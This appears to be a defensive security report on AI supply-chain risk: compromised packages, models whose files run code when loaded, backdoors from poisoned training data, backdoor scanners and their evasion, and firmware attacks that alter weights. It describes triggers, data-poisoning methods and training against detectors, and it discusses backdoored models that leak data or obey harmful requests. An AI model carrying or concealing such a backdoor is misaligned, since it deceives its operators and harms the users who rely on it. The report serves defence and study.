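| Short-lived publishing credentials | Probably stop it | Failed | Try to publish a dummy package from a laptop with every stored key |
| Separate build and release environments | Stop it | Failed | Have the scanning job list the names of all secrets it can read |
| Two-person approval | Doesn't stop it | Failed | Give a tester copies of two engineers' tokens and let them try to approve a dummy release |
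| Provenance checks | Stop it, if users insist on them | Might stop it, if users check the exact source | Submit a package built from a copy of the repository and check that the verifier rejects it |

### What users of a package can do

Pinning means listing the exact version of every package that a build may use. Pinning by hash also records a checksum for each file, and the installer refuses any file that doesn't match. In March, pinning protected the many people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, because LiteLLM had pinned the packages inside it. The hash is needed as well as the version name because an attacker can point a version label at different code, as happened with Trivy, but can't make that code match the old hash.

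Moving to Docker after March would not have been enough in October, because the attacker poisoned the official images too. Systems that fetched whichever image was labelled "latest" received the malware, while those pinned to an older image by its hash did not. Pinning does not help if the new image is already poisoned when a developer updates the pin, as it would have been at noon UTC on 21 October.

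The pins have to cover packages that other packages install as dependencies. SOCRadar names DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI among the tools that could install LiteLLM as a dependency, so a company could have been a victim in March without choosing LiteLLM. The main drawback of pinning is that updates are no longer automatic. Tools can propose them, but somebody has to accept them, and if nobody maintains the pins, the company ends up running versions with known flaws.

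A waiting period prevents a build from using a release until the release reaches a certain age. A one-day wait would have protected against both LiteLLM attacks and the August 2025 compromise of Nx, a build tool for developers. Eight malicious versions of Nx stayed available for five hours and 20 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*.

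Waiting only helps if somebody else examines the release in the meantime. In March, a victim examined it because their computer had crashed, which wouldn't have happened if everyone had waited. The October case is more encouraging. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security firms spotted the malicious version within six minutes of publication, so the warning didn't depend on careless early users. A patient attacker can still outlast any reasonable wait, as the SolarWinds intruders did when their malicious update went unnoticed for months. A relabelled release like Trivy's might also get through, because a tool that checks the age of the label would treat the release as old.

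Limiting a machine's outgoing traffic to approved addresses works after malware is already running. The malware can still collect secrets, but it can't send them to any other address. Both LiteLLM attacks used newly created domains that resembled the project's own (one ended in .cloud and the other in .dev). Someone skimming a log might have missed these domains, but they would not have been on the approved list.

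The Nx malware would have been harder to contain with traffic limits, because it uploaded stolen data to new public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts, and most build machines need to reach GitHub. Traffic limits also do nothing against malware that destroys data. Build servers contact a small and predictable set of addresses, so introducing limits there takes a few weeks of fixing things that break. The burden is much greater on developers' laptops, and many organisations will reasonably decide against strict limits there.

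A software inventory shortens the search for affected machines after an attack, though it can't stop the attack itself. A build machine may exist for only five minutes, long enough to install a bad package, and an inventory of today's machines would miss it even though the attacker has its keys. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points to a similar problem with Docker, where a deployment file that specifies "latest" doesn't show which image ran. A useful inventory therefore records the hash of everything that ran and when it ran. Generating an inventory is easy, but keeping it complete takes continuing effort.

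Quick revocation would probably have helped more than any other single defence, because a credential that should have been cancelled helped to start each attack. Aqua's mistake was to replace keys gradually while the attacker could still read the replacements. It is safer to cancel every old key before issuing new ones, although some systems will stop working in between. LiteLLM's staff flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody checked that they had been revoked. The only good way to check is to try the old key and confirm that it fails.

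Victims face the same task after an attack, and they have little time to do it. Wiz saw the October attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours. But Channel 24's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026) quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that some keys stolen in March still worked almost five months later.

### What the publisher can do

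The PyPI keys that the attackers stole in March worked from anywhere and were not due to expire soon. With Trusted Publishing, PyPI instead recognises one particular build process and gives it a publishing token that expires within minutes. Setting this up takes little effort, but the publisher must also delete the old keys, or the attackers can keep using them.

Short-lived credentials would probably have stopped the March attack, but a compromised scanner might request a fresh token if it runs in the same environment as the release step. Running the two in separate environments prevents this. Dholakia and Jaff planned to divide LiteLLM's process into unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, each isolated from the others. A compromised scanner would then have no publishing keys to steal. Separation takes engineering time and makes builds somewhat slower and harder to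 debug.

LiteLLM had adopted both measures by October, but neither stopped the attack that month. They prevent a thief from publishing outside the official process or from reaching the publishing step through a weaker step. The October attacker held the owner's token and could rewrite the official process, so the registry received a valid token from the build process it had been set up to trust.

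Two-person approval is meant for this situation, but it failed in October because LiteLLM had relaxed its rule earlier that week. According to IT-Administrator, LiteLLM wanted two engineers to be able to ship bug fixes to customers every day. The new rule let any two engineers start and approve a release, without the account tied to the office laptop that had been required before. The attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens, which was enough to satisfy the new rule.

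Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing any given engineer's token. If the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing two particular tokens is 1%. If one break-in exposes both, the chance is close to 10%, and requiring a second approval adds almost no protection. Approval should therefore require something that a thief can't copy from a server, such as a physical security key that the approver has to touch.

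The stricter rule might not have held. Someone with the owner's powers might have been able to switch it off, and IT-Administrator reports that the attacker did switch off the protection on the project's main code branches. No approval rule inside LiteLLM would have stopped the March attack, because the attackers bypassed the approval step by uploading directly to PyPI.

Provenance is a record that lets users check how a publisher built a package. The open framework SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of provenance and build security. At build level 1, the publisher supplies the record, but an attacker could forge it. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps.

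A user who insisted on SLSA level 2 would have rejected the malicious LiteLLM packages from March. They came from outside LiteLLM's build system and had no matching release in the official repository, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware that spreads through Kubernetes* (2026). But LiteLLM announced its plan to add SLSA provenance that spring, after the attack, so a strict user would have had to stop using the package altogether. Strict provenance checks usually have this drawback. Publishers have only modest work to do, but users have to do without every package whose publisher hasn't done it.

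The October packages came out of the genuine process with valid signatures. Even level 3 wouldn't have prevented this, because it protects the build from outside interference but doesn't check whether the instructions are malicious. The attacker left one clue in the container image's build record, which Help Net Security reports gave the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm". A signature check alone would have accepted this, and a person might easily miss the hyphen, but a tool that compared the whole name with an expected value would have refused the image.

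That catch would have depended on luck, because an attacker with the owner's powers could probably have put the malicious code in the real repository for a few minutes and produced a flawless record. SLSA has a separate source track whose top level requires two people to review every change, but a thief who holds both accounts could get around that rule, as with LiteLLM's approval rule. LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with a method that needs none, which leaves one less secret to steal, but a hijacked release process would still produce valid signatures.

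### Waiting against patching

Waiting before installing new releases delays security fixes as well as malware. After the March attack, the LiteLLM project advised users to pin a version it knew to be clean, such as 1.82.6. LiteLLM (2026) later disclosed a flaw in the part of its proxy server that checks keys, which let outsiders send commands to the database. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Anyone who ran the proxy, followed the March advice and never updated the pin was therefore running a version without the malware but with this flaw. Sysdig, a cloud security firm, saw attackers exploiting it within 36 hours of the public advisory.

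FutureSearch (2026), the company whose engineer discovered the March malware, had a milder version of this problem. Partly because of the malware, it had got into the habit of staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM, which later led it to deploy a version with a billing fault that the project had fixed three weeks earlier.

Waiting w days to install a new release is worthwhile when p × M is greater than w × q × F. Here p is the chance that the release is malicious and that someone exposes it during the wait, and M is the damage it would do. The chance per day that an attacker exploits the flaw the release repairs is q, and F is the damage from that.

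Most releases repair no serious security flaw, so q is close to zero and waiting does little more than delay new features. If one release in 2,000 is malicious and both kinds of damage are equal (again invented figures), a one-day wait is worthwhile only when the daily chance of exploitation is below 0.05%. After an advisory, the chance is far higher for a proxy that is open to the internet and has a published flaw in its login check, so its owner should patch immediately.

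The comparison also suggests that a short wait is better than a long one. The right-hand side grows every day, while p grows slowly once security firms have examined the release. In the LiteLLM and Nx cases, waiting a day would have helped as much as waiting a month. But people found these attacks quickly, and attacks that take longer to find are less likely to appear in such a list. About one to three days seems a sensible default, but the evidence isn't good enough to choose between one and three.

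A waiting rule therefore needs an exception for urgent repairs, and attackers will try to exploit it by describing malware as an urgent repair. Before making an exception, the user can require a published advisory that names a flaw in a feature they use, and can first run the new version on a machine with no real secrets and no open route to the internet. Taking the vulnerable service off the public internet in the meantime lowers q and makes a day's delay tolerable. The insurer can usually wait if its LiteLLM proxy accepts connections only from its own staff network.

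The exception may matter more in future. LiteLLM argues that AI agents can turn a published patch into a working attack before users have upgraded, and it has decided to distribute the most severe fixes privately before publishing them. Users outside the private channel will then receive those fixes at the same time as attackers, who can start building an attack immediately.

### Code that changes the model and steals nothing

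The malware in both LiteLLM attacks had to read secrets and send them out, and defenders know how to look for that. Altered code can also make the model worse without touching any secrets. Researchers have demonstrated this, but neither LiteLLM attack did it, and it suits fewer attackers, those who want a particular system to fail in a particular way.

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, designed an attack on robustness, a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters the input slightly. Their attacker uses an ordinary supply chain weakness to add innocent-looking code to a machine learning project. The attack relies on Python letting any package that a program loads replace another package's functions while the program runs, so the malicious code needn't be in the training library it sabotages.

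A small change to such code could undermine adversarial training, a standard way of making models robust. At each step, the training program searches for the small alteration to an image that most confuses the model, then trains the model on the altered image. The developer limits the size of the alteration to, say, eight levels of brightness per pixel. If tampered code applied a limit of one instead, training would finish normally and accuracy on ordinary images might even improve. The model would be much easier to fool than its developers believed, and only a robustness test run with clean code would reveal the problem.

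The same researchers used a language model to analyse discussions in the 50 leading machine learning projects on GitHub. Contributors showed about as much awareness of supply chain security as contributors to other software projects. Discussions are only a loose guide to what people do, but the finding gives no reason to think that machine learning developers are watching for attacks specific to their field.

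DiffusionHijack, another research attack, tampers with random number generation in image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. In the simplest version, the noise, the prompt and the weights fully determine the picture, so an attacker who replaces the random number generator controls the noise and can push the output towards a picture of their choice. The model file is unchanged, so a checksum of the weights would still match and a scan of the file would find nothing.

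The nine defences are less useful here. Traffic limits and revocation are irrelevant because the code sends nothing out and steals no keys. Pinning still keeps out new code. A waiting period probably helps less than it did in October, since a scanner can recognise code that reads passwords at startup much more easily than a changed constant in a numerical routine. The best general check is comparing the installed package with its public source, which would expose code an attacker added only to the package. If the change went through the public repository, a reviewer has to understand the mathematics well enough to notice it.

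Testing the code's behaviour directly is more promising. A random number generator should produce the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so a team can compare its output with that of a clean copy on another machine. The team can compare a model's answers to fixed questions in the same way. Neither test will catch code that waits for a trigger or detects that it is being tested.

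The insurer can also remove part of the risk by setting the serving software to always pick the language model's most probable next word. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software normally uses a random number to pick one, so a tampered random number generator could steer the wording of an answer about a policy. Without the random draw, answers are more repetitive, which an insurer may not mind.

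## Tampered models and poisoned training data

The insurer also downloads a model, and the file can harm the insurer in two ways. It may run code on the insurer's machine as soon as a program loads it, much as a malicious package does. Or the weights may contain a backdoor that does nothing on loading. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction and offers malware scanning as a defence against the first danger only.

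### Files that run code when a program loads them

Many Python programs save models with pickle, the language's built-in method for turning an object into a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. Some instructions call a function, and the file specifies which function and what arguments to pass. An attacker who can edit the file can therefore run any command on the computer that loads it.

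Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) explain in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* that other formats share this weakness. Dill, Joblib and PyTorch's usual save format all build on pickle, so they inherit it. The H5 format, common for models made with the Keras framework, can include a layer that contains an arbitrary function. Casey and colleagues also class ONNX, an exchange format, as unsafe, but that attack is weaker because the malicious code sits in the file's descriptive metadata and the attacker still has to get the victim to extract and run it.

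They class only the safetensors format as safe. It stores the weights as plain numbers and can't store functions or the model's architecture, so the loading program has nothing to execute. A well-known library normally supplies the architecture, but some model repositories include their own Python file to define it, and loading the model that way could run malicious code. A sensible rule is to accept only safetensors and refuse any code that comes with the model. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the insurer can convert it on an isolated machine that holds no secrets.

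Hugging Face scans pickle files and flags dangerous contents using lists of what is and isn't allowed. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that such lists are inherently incomplete. A warning is still a good reason to reject a file, but a file without one may contain something dangerous that the lists miss.

Neither safetensors nor the scanner helps against a backdoor in the weights. A backdoored file contains the same kind of numbers as a clean one, with slightly different values, and has no suspicious instructions for the scanner to detect.

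### How a backdoor gets into the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example of poisoned training data. A developer trains a model to name the capital of Peru correctly even if the user suggests Quito. An attacker adds training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:" and whose answers agree with whatever the user suggested. The finished model says Quito if the user suggests it and types the phrase, and Lima otherwise. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%.

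An attacker can do this to their own model and upload it, but then has to wait for someone to choose it. Alternatively, they can slip examples into somebody else's training data, for instance by publishing web pages that a developer will collect. That could reach a much more popular model, but the attacker doesn't control the rest of the training.

Earlier research on poisoned web data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words)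 per parameter.

Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. With 250 such documents, the attack worked on models of every size tested, even though the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, that is one document in 620,000.

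The result held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant, to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiment, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

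The study by Souly and colleagues is good evidence that a developer can't count on a huge dataset to dilute poisoned documents. But it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in a commercial assistant. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and of little use to a fraudster, and more complicated behaviour may take more examples. The largest model tested was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

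The insurer has more control over its own fine-tuning examples, but the people who write them pose a greater threat. A contractor who writes the answers can both insert an odd phrase and choose the answer that the model learns, while a policyholder who sends in questions can only insert the phrase. A second person could read a few thousand examples, but could easily miss a plausible wrong answer after an unremarkable phrase.

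### Searching a model for backdoors

The best-documented scanner for language models is Microsoft's, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It uses the paper's finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. It then collects strings that recur in the output and tests each as a possible trigger by placing it before ordinary questions. A real trigger should make the answers unusually predictable and different from normal, and the model should process it almost separately from the question. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

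BAIT, a competing scanner, searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, it won both language-model rounds of a competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Khilar's method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned ones, without running the suspect model, and looks for a token on which the change acts unusually strongly compared with several clean fine-tunes. In the Peru example it picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. The simplest approach is to feed a model's answers back to it as new prompts and watch for strange output. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this on six models.

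| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms | What defeats it or may defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 with a fixed response; 5 of 6 that write insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | Triggers that are topics, not phrases |
| BAIT | Perfect separation in the competition; 43% to 92% in Microsoft's tests, depending on the model | None on the clean models in a later test | Triggers based on the length of the input |
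| Khilar's method | 14 of 14 on small models | 0 of 6 clean models | Training the model to avoid detection |
| Feeding answers back | A trigger in 2.16% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts on clean models | Triggers the model never happens to write |

The last row counts attempts, not models, so its percentages aren't comparable with those in the other rows. A tester can make hundreds of attempts on one model, and false alarms accumulate along with discoveries.

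Bullwinkel and colleagues have an interest in their own scanner doing better than BAIT, but their lower figures for BAIT also give reason to be cautious about results reported by a method's inventors. Their scanner raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 25%.

False alarms matter because backdoored models are presumably rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 88% of them and flags 1% of clean models (the first and last figures are invented). Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 backdoored ones and 999 clean ones, so about 92% of its alarms would be false. Microsoft's scanner also produces a candidate trigger that a person can test. A model that passes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having a backdoor, instead of 1 in 1,000, if the attacker used the kind of backdoor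 the scanner can find.

An attacker has little reason to choose a trigger that is easy to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor. That experiment tested only the assumption behind Microsoft's scanner, not the whole scanner, but it suggests that a trigger spread over a whole topic rarely leaks. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed backdoors that activate once the input passes a certain length. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal workings to identify triggers based on meaning, and succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

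Attackers can also train directly against a detector. Khilar penalised the model during training for showing the pattern that the detection method looks for. The method then failed on all eight models, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't change. In a second attack, Khilar excluded the early layers that the method examines from training and filled them with random noise, which also hid the trigger without impairing the model. These are one independent researcher's results on small models, but the attacks needed few resources. Microsoft's scanner hasn't been tested in an equivalent way, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could make a trigger more specific and so harder to find.

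Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that an attacker who sets the weights of certain networks directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. Khilar notes that these proofs don't cover an attacker who can only plant the backdoor through poisoned training examples. The proofs also concern simpler networks than language models, so they don't justify giving up on scanning, though they are a reason not to expect a perfect scanner.

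### Watching the model while it runs

A defender can try to detect when a backdoor's trigger takes effect instead of finding the trigger in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity without showing it the trigger. Given one triggered input and one ordinary input, the classifier correctly identified the triggered one more than 99% of the time. However, the backdoored models were built for research, and nobody had trained them to evade such a classifier.

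*SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors using a small "draft" model, which many serving systems already run to speed up a large one. The draft model proposes the next few words, and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor takes effect, the large model's output diverges from the draft's, so it accepts fewer of the proposed words. The method missed at most 0.3% of triggered queries in the main experiments. Most false alarms came from short answers, which an insurer's assistant might give often. If an attacker has put the same backdoor in both models, they will produce the same malicious answer and the method may miss it, so the draft model has to come from a source that the attacker couldn't also have reached.

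### What signatures, sources and records prove

A signature on a model file shows who published it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the publisher is honest or that the publisher's training data was clean. LiteLLM's October release was bad despite its valid signatures, and a signed model could be too. Checking signatures still protects against someone swapping the file on a hub or in transit, so it is worth doing whenever a publisher offers them.

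A signature can also mislead a buyer who forgets which file was signed. The insurer's copy came from a third party that had converted the weights to a more compact format. Conversion changes the file, so the developer's signature no longer applies. A signature by the converter proves only that the file came from the converter. The insurer could avoid this by downloading the developer's own file, checking its signature and converting it in-house.

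Buying from a few accountable developers reduces the number of people who could have tampered with a model, though it doesn't prove anything about a particular one. A company with a reputation, contracts and a legal address has more to lose than an anonymous account, but this protects mainly against dishonest publishers. A reputable developer may have trained on poisoned web pages without knowing it, and its popularity makes it a better target for attackers.

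Data provenance has a similar gap, because the records can be complete and accurate for all 250 poisoned documents without showing that they are poisoned. The records do let a developer remove a source later found to be bad and identify the models trained on it. They are more useful for the insurer's own examples, where knowing who wrote each answer could lead directly to a dishonest contractor.

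### Why fine-tuning isn't a reliable cure

The fine-tuning that the insurer does anyway might weaken a backdoor, but it may not remove it. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. But in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and that training on deliberately provocative prompts made them harder to detect.

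Fine-tuning can even make things worse. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks that an attacker can use fine-tuning itself as the trigger. The model would then pass every test on the day of the download and misbehave only after the insurer had trained it, so any testing has to be repeated on the fine-tuned version.

Specialised methods remove backdoors better than ordinary fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training that improved removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger. Removal is easier when the trigger is known. One team in the IARPA programme used reconstructed triggers to cut the share of triggered inputs on which a backdoor worked in text models from 98.7% to 5.8%. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains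 an unsolved problem.

### Limiting what a backdoored model can do

The most dependable defence is to assume that the model may have a backdoor and limit what it can do. The danger is greatest when a model can use tools, such as those that look up records or send messages. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested models with backdoors that make them leak data through their tools. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, while scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%.

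The insurer's assistant needs only the policy of the person asking. If the database returns only that policy, a triggered model can't reveal another customer's details. If the assistant can send messages only to that customer, it can't post the policy details elsewhere. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because a backdoored model may not follow instructions in its prompt.

Permissions limit theft much better than they limit bad advice. A model that may only answer questions can still generate a false answer, such as that a policyholder's flood damage is covered. A person or a separate program should check the policy itself for any answer that commits the insurer to pay. This takes staff time, and it becomes much more expensive if the insurer wants the model to approve claims unaided.

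### How this layer compares with packages

Malicious packages far outnumber malicious models in the available counts. CIO Influence's *The Hidden Costs of AI at Scale* (2026), which reproduces an announcement from the software security company JFrog, reports 177,000 new malicious packages and 495 malicious AI models, a ratio of about 360 to 1. The ratio depends on how hard JFrog looked for each, and JFrog sells tools for both problems. The figures also don't show how many people downloaded the files.

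The 495 models are almost certainly examples of the first danger, code that runs when a model is loaded. eSecurity Planet's *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026* (2026) describes them as capable of stealing credentials, which weights can't do by themselves. There seems to be no comparable count of weight backdoors. Two of the models in Microsoft's tests came from Hugging Face, but both have "backdoor" in their names and look like research material. Weight backdoors may be rare, or nobody may have looked for them properly.

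A model file that carries code is easier to defend against than a malicious package, because the insurer can refuse the unsafe formats but can't run its system without packages. Backdoors in a model's weights are much harder to detect than either. People noticed the LiteLLM malware within hours, but a backdoored model could give correct answers for years before somebody used the trigger.

A backdoored model usually has to be replaced. The insurer would have to download a different base model, fine-tune it again and repeat its tests, which might take days or weeks but wouldn't require new machines. If the backdoor only changed answers, there would be no stolen keys to replace, but the insurer would need to find the affected answers. If it had kept dated logs of questions and answers, with the hash of the model that produced each answer, it could search them for the trigger once someone had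 discovered it.

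## Attacks through firmware and server management controllers

The hash in the insurer's logs identifies the model file that a server loaded. An attacker who controls the right firmware can later change the weights in memory without changing the file, so the hash would still match. In October 2026, Eclypsium, a firmware security company, published a demonstration of such an attack on an NVIDIA platform.

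### The small computers inside a server

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer inside a server that lets administrators manage the server remotely. It has its own processor, memory, operating system and user accounts, and it keeps working when the server is switched off. According to *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference (Moore, 2026), one login to a BMC gives access to the server's keyboard and screen, power switch, firmware updates and choice of boot disk.

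Some BMCs can also read and write part of the server's main memory. The operating system can't see this because the BMC accesses the memory directly. In 2019 researchers used this ability to recover encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked.

A data processing unit (DPU) sits between a server and its network. It takes over networking, encryption and some security work from the main processor, and runs its own operating system. Some owners want a DPU to read the server's memory. For example, NVIDIA's security tool Argus runs on its BlueField DPUs and analyses memory for signs of an attack. An intruder who gains control of the DPU may also be able to read that memory.

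GPU firmware starts the GPU and manages it while it runs. Malicious GPU firmware could in principle alter weights or calculations inside the GPU, but there is much less public evidence of attacks on GPU firmware than of attacks on BMCs.

Boot code, which on most servers follows a standard called UEFI, prepares the processor and memory and then starts the operating system. Malicious boot code can therefore change the operating system before any antivirus program is running.

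### Changing a model's weights in memory

Eclypsium's researchers remotely altered the weights of a model on NVIDIA hardware. In one case, the model gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a far higher probability, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. In another, a model running on the tampered hardware told someone with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The researchers say that the attack takes less than a minute and that the user notices nothing.

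The attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches the server's DPU or BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. An intruder already inside the data centre's network or a dishonest administrator might have this access, but someone who only sends questions to the model over the internet does not.

NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about everything in these scenarios and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. The usual protection is an IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of memory each device can reach. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says their effect depends on how operators configure and use them. Both companies can be right, so defenders most need to know how many data centres have these protections switched off, but there seems to be no public figure.

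Eclypsium also has a commercial interest in this danger, but two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and found them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks, in which a device reads or writes memory without going through the processor.

A restart would normally load clean weights from the disk, but an attacker with a lasting foothold on the DPU could change them again. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael gained such a foothold by bypassing the signature check that a BlueField-3 DPU makes when it starts. They installed what they call the first known DPU bootkit (malicious code that runs before the operating system), and from there attacked the memory of the DPU's host server.

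Changing one particular answer without spoiling the others takes some preparation. An attacker targeting the insurer could do much of it on the public copy of the insurer's open-weight model. The insurer's fine-tuned weights differ slightly from the public ones, so a change worked out on the public copy might not have quite the same effect.

### Flaws that let attackers in, and one implant

Attackers have already exploited CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that lets them take over BMCs without a password. The flaw is in MegaRAC, BMC software from the firm AMI that also appears in other companies' products under their own names. According to an article reposted on the mailing list of WLUG, a Linux users' group, a simple web request could get past the login, and Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025 with code showing how to create an administrator account.

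On 25 June 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to *BTS #54*, an Eclypsium podcast episode. The listing is good evidence that someone used the flaw against a real system, but not that any victim ran machine learning.

More such flaws are likely. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits. Moore used language models to search firmware from 40 vendors, processing 38 billion tokens in a month, and ended with 123 confirmed findings. This supports the earlier suspicion that AI speeds up the search for firmware flaws, but Moore has worked on BMCs since at least 2013, and a beginner using the same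 models might have found far fewer.

*Speed Kills* (Danduri and Machiry, May 2026) reports a different weakness, which affects AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run models. Danduri and Machiry tested seven accelerators, from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. On six of them, a malicious application could make the accelerator do things the application had no permission to do. This is called a "confused deputy" attack. The operating system restricts what the application can reach, but those restrictions don't apply to the accelerator, which can't properly check which memory the application may use.

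Danduri and Machiry estimate that the problem affects more than 100 million devices. They studied accelerators in edge and embedded devices, such as cameras and industrial sensors, so their result provides little evidence about data-centre GPUs. Their proposed defence checks the accelerator's requests when needed. In a simulation, it slowed the accelerator by about 15%.

As far as anyone knows, CVE-2024-54085, the accelerator weakness and the bugs that Moore and NVIDIA found are accidental flaws. Eclypsium's attack on model weights was a research demonstration. iLOBleed, however, is an implant that an attacker planted in the BMCs of HPE servers. It had been there since about 2020, and the security firm Amnpardaz reported it in 2021. It could wipe a server's disks on command, and when an administrator upgraded the BMC's firmware, it faked the upgrade and stayed in place.

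An implant like iLOBleed counts as a supply chain compromise only if the victim buys or rents the server with the implant already installed. Renters of bare-metal servers, where one customer has the whole machine, are particularly exposed. Moore describes several BMCs that accept commands without a BMC password from anyone with full control of the server's operating system. A malicious customer could use this access to leave the server compromised for the next customer. A customer who rents only a virtual machine normally lacks full control of the server's own operating system.

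Attackers may also be trying to obtain firmware code to study. Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers* reports that the criminal group INC Ransom claimed in December 2026 to have stolen 650 gigabytes of data from NVIDIA, including firmware and debugging materials for BMCs. Nobody has confirmed the theft. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026) notes that NVIDIA found no sign of an intrusion after another group made a similar claim in November. Stolen code would make flaws easier to find, but altered firmware would still need a valid signature wherever the machine checks for one.

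### Cheap defences for the owner of a server

The cheapest defence is to put BMC and DPU management connections on a separate network that only administrators can reach. An attacker who can't reach a BMC over the network can't exploit CVE-2024-54085 remotely, even if the BMC is unpatched. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends treating management systems as Tier-0, the category for systems whose compromise endangers everything else, because an intrusion into them can spread across a whole cluster.

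Many owners haven't isolated their BMCs. Moore, whose company runZero sells software for finding exposed equipment, identified 83,659 BMCs on the public internet in 2026. The specification for IPMI, a common management protocol, requires a BMC to send a value derived from a user's password before that user has logged in, which lets an attacker guess passwords offline. In Moore's scan, 59% of the hosts that answered IPMI requests sent such a value. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports 67% from a separate count. Moore's total includes decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, which may explain some of the difference.

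A BMC that its owner believes is isolated may share a cable with the server's ordinary traffic, because some servers let the BMC use the main network port. Owners can check by trying to open each BMC's login page from an ordinary server. Network isolation also doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over the server's operating system and reaches the BMC from inside the machine. Long random passwords help against the IPMI problem. Owners who don't need a DPU's extra functions can run a BlueField-3 as a plain network card, and NVIDIA says the DPU's own operating system doesn't start in that mode.

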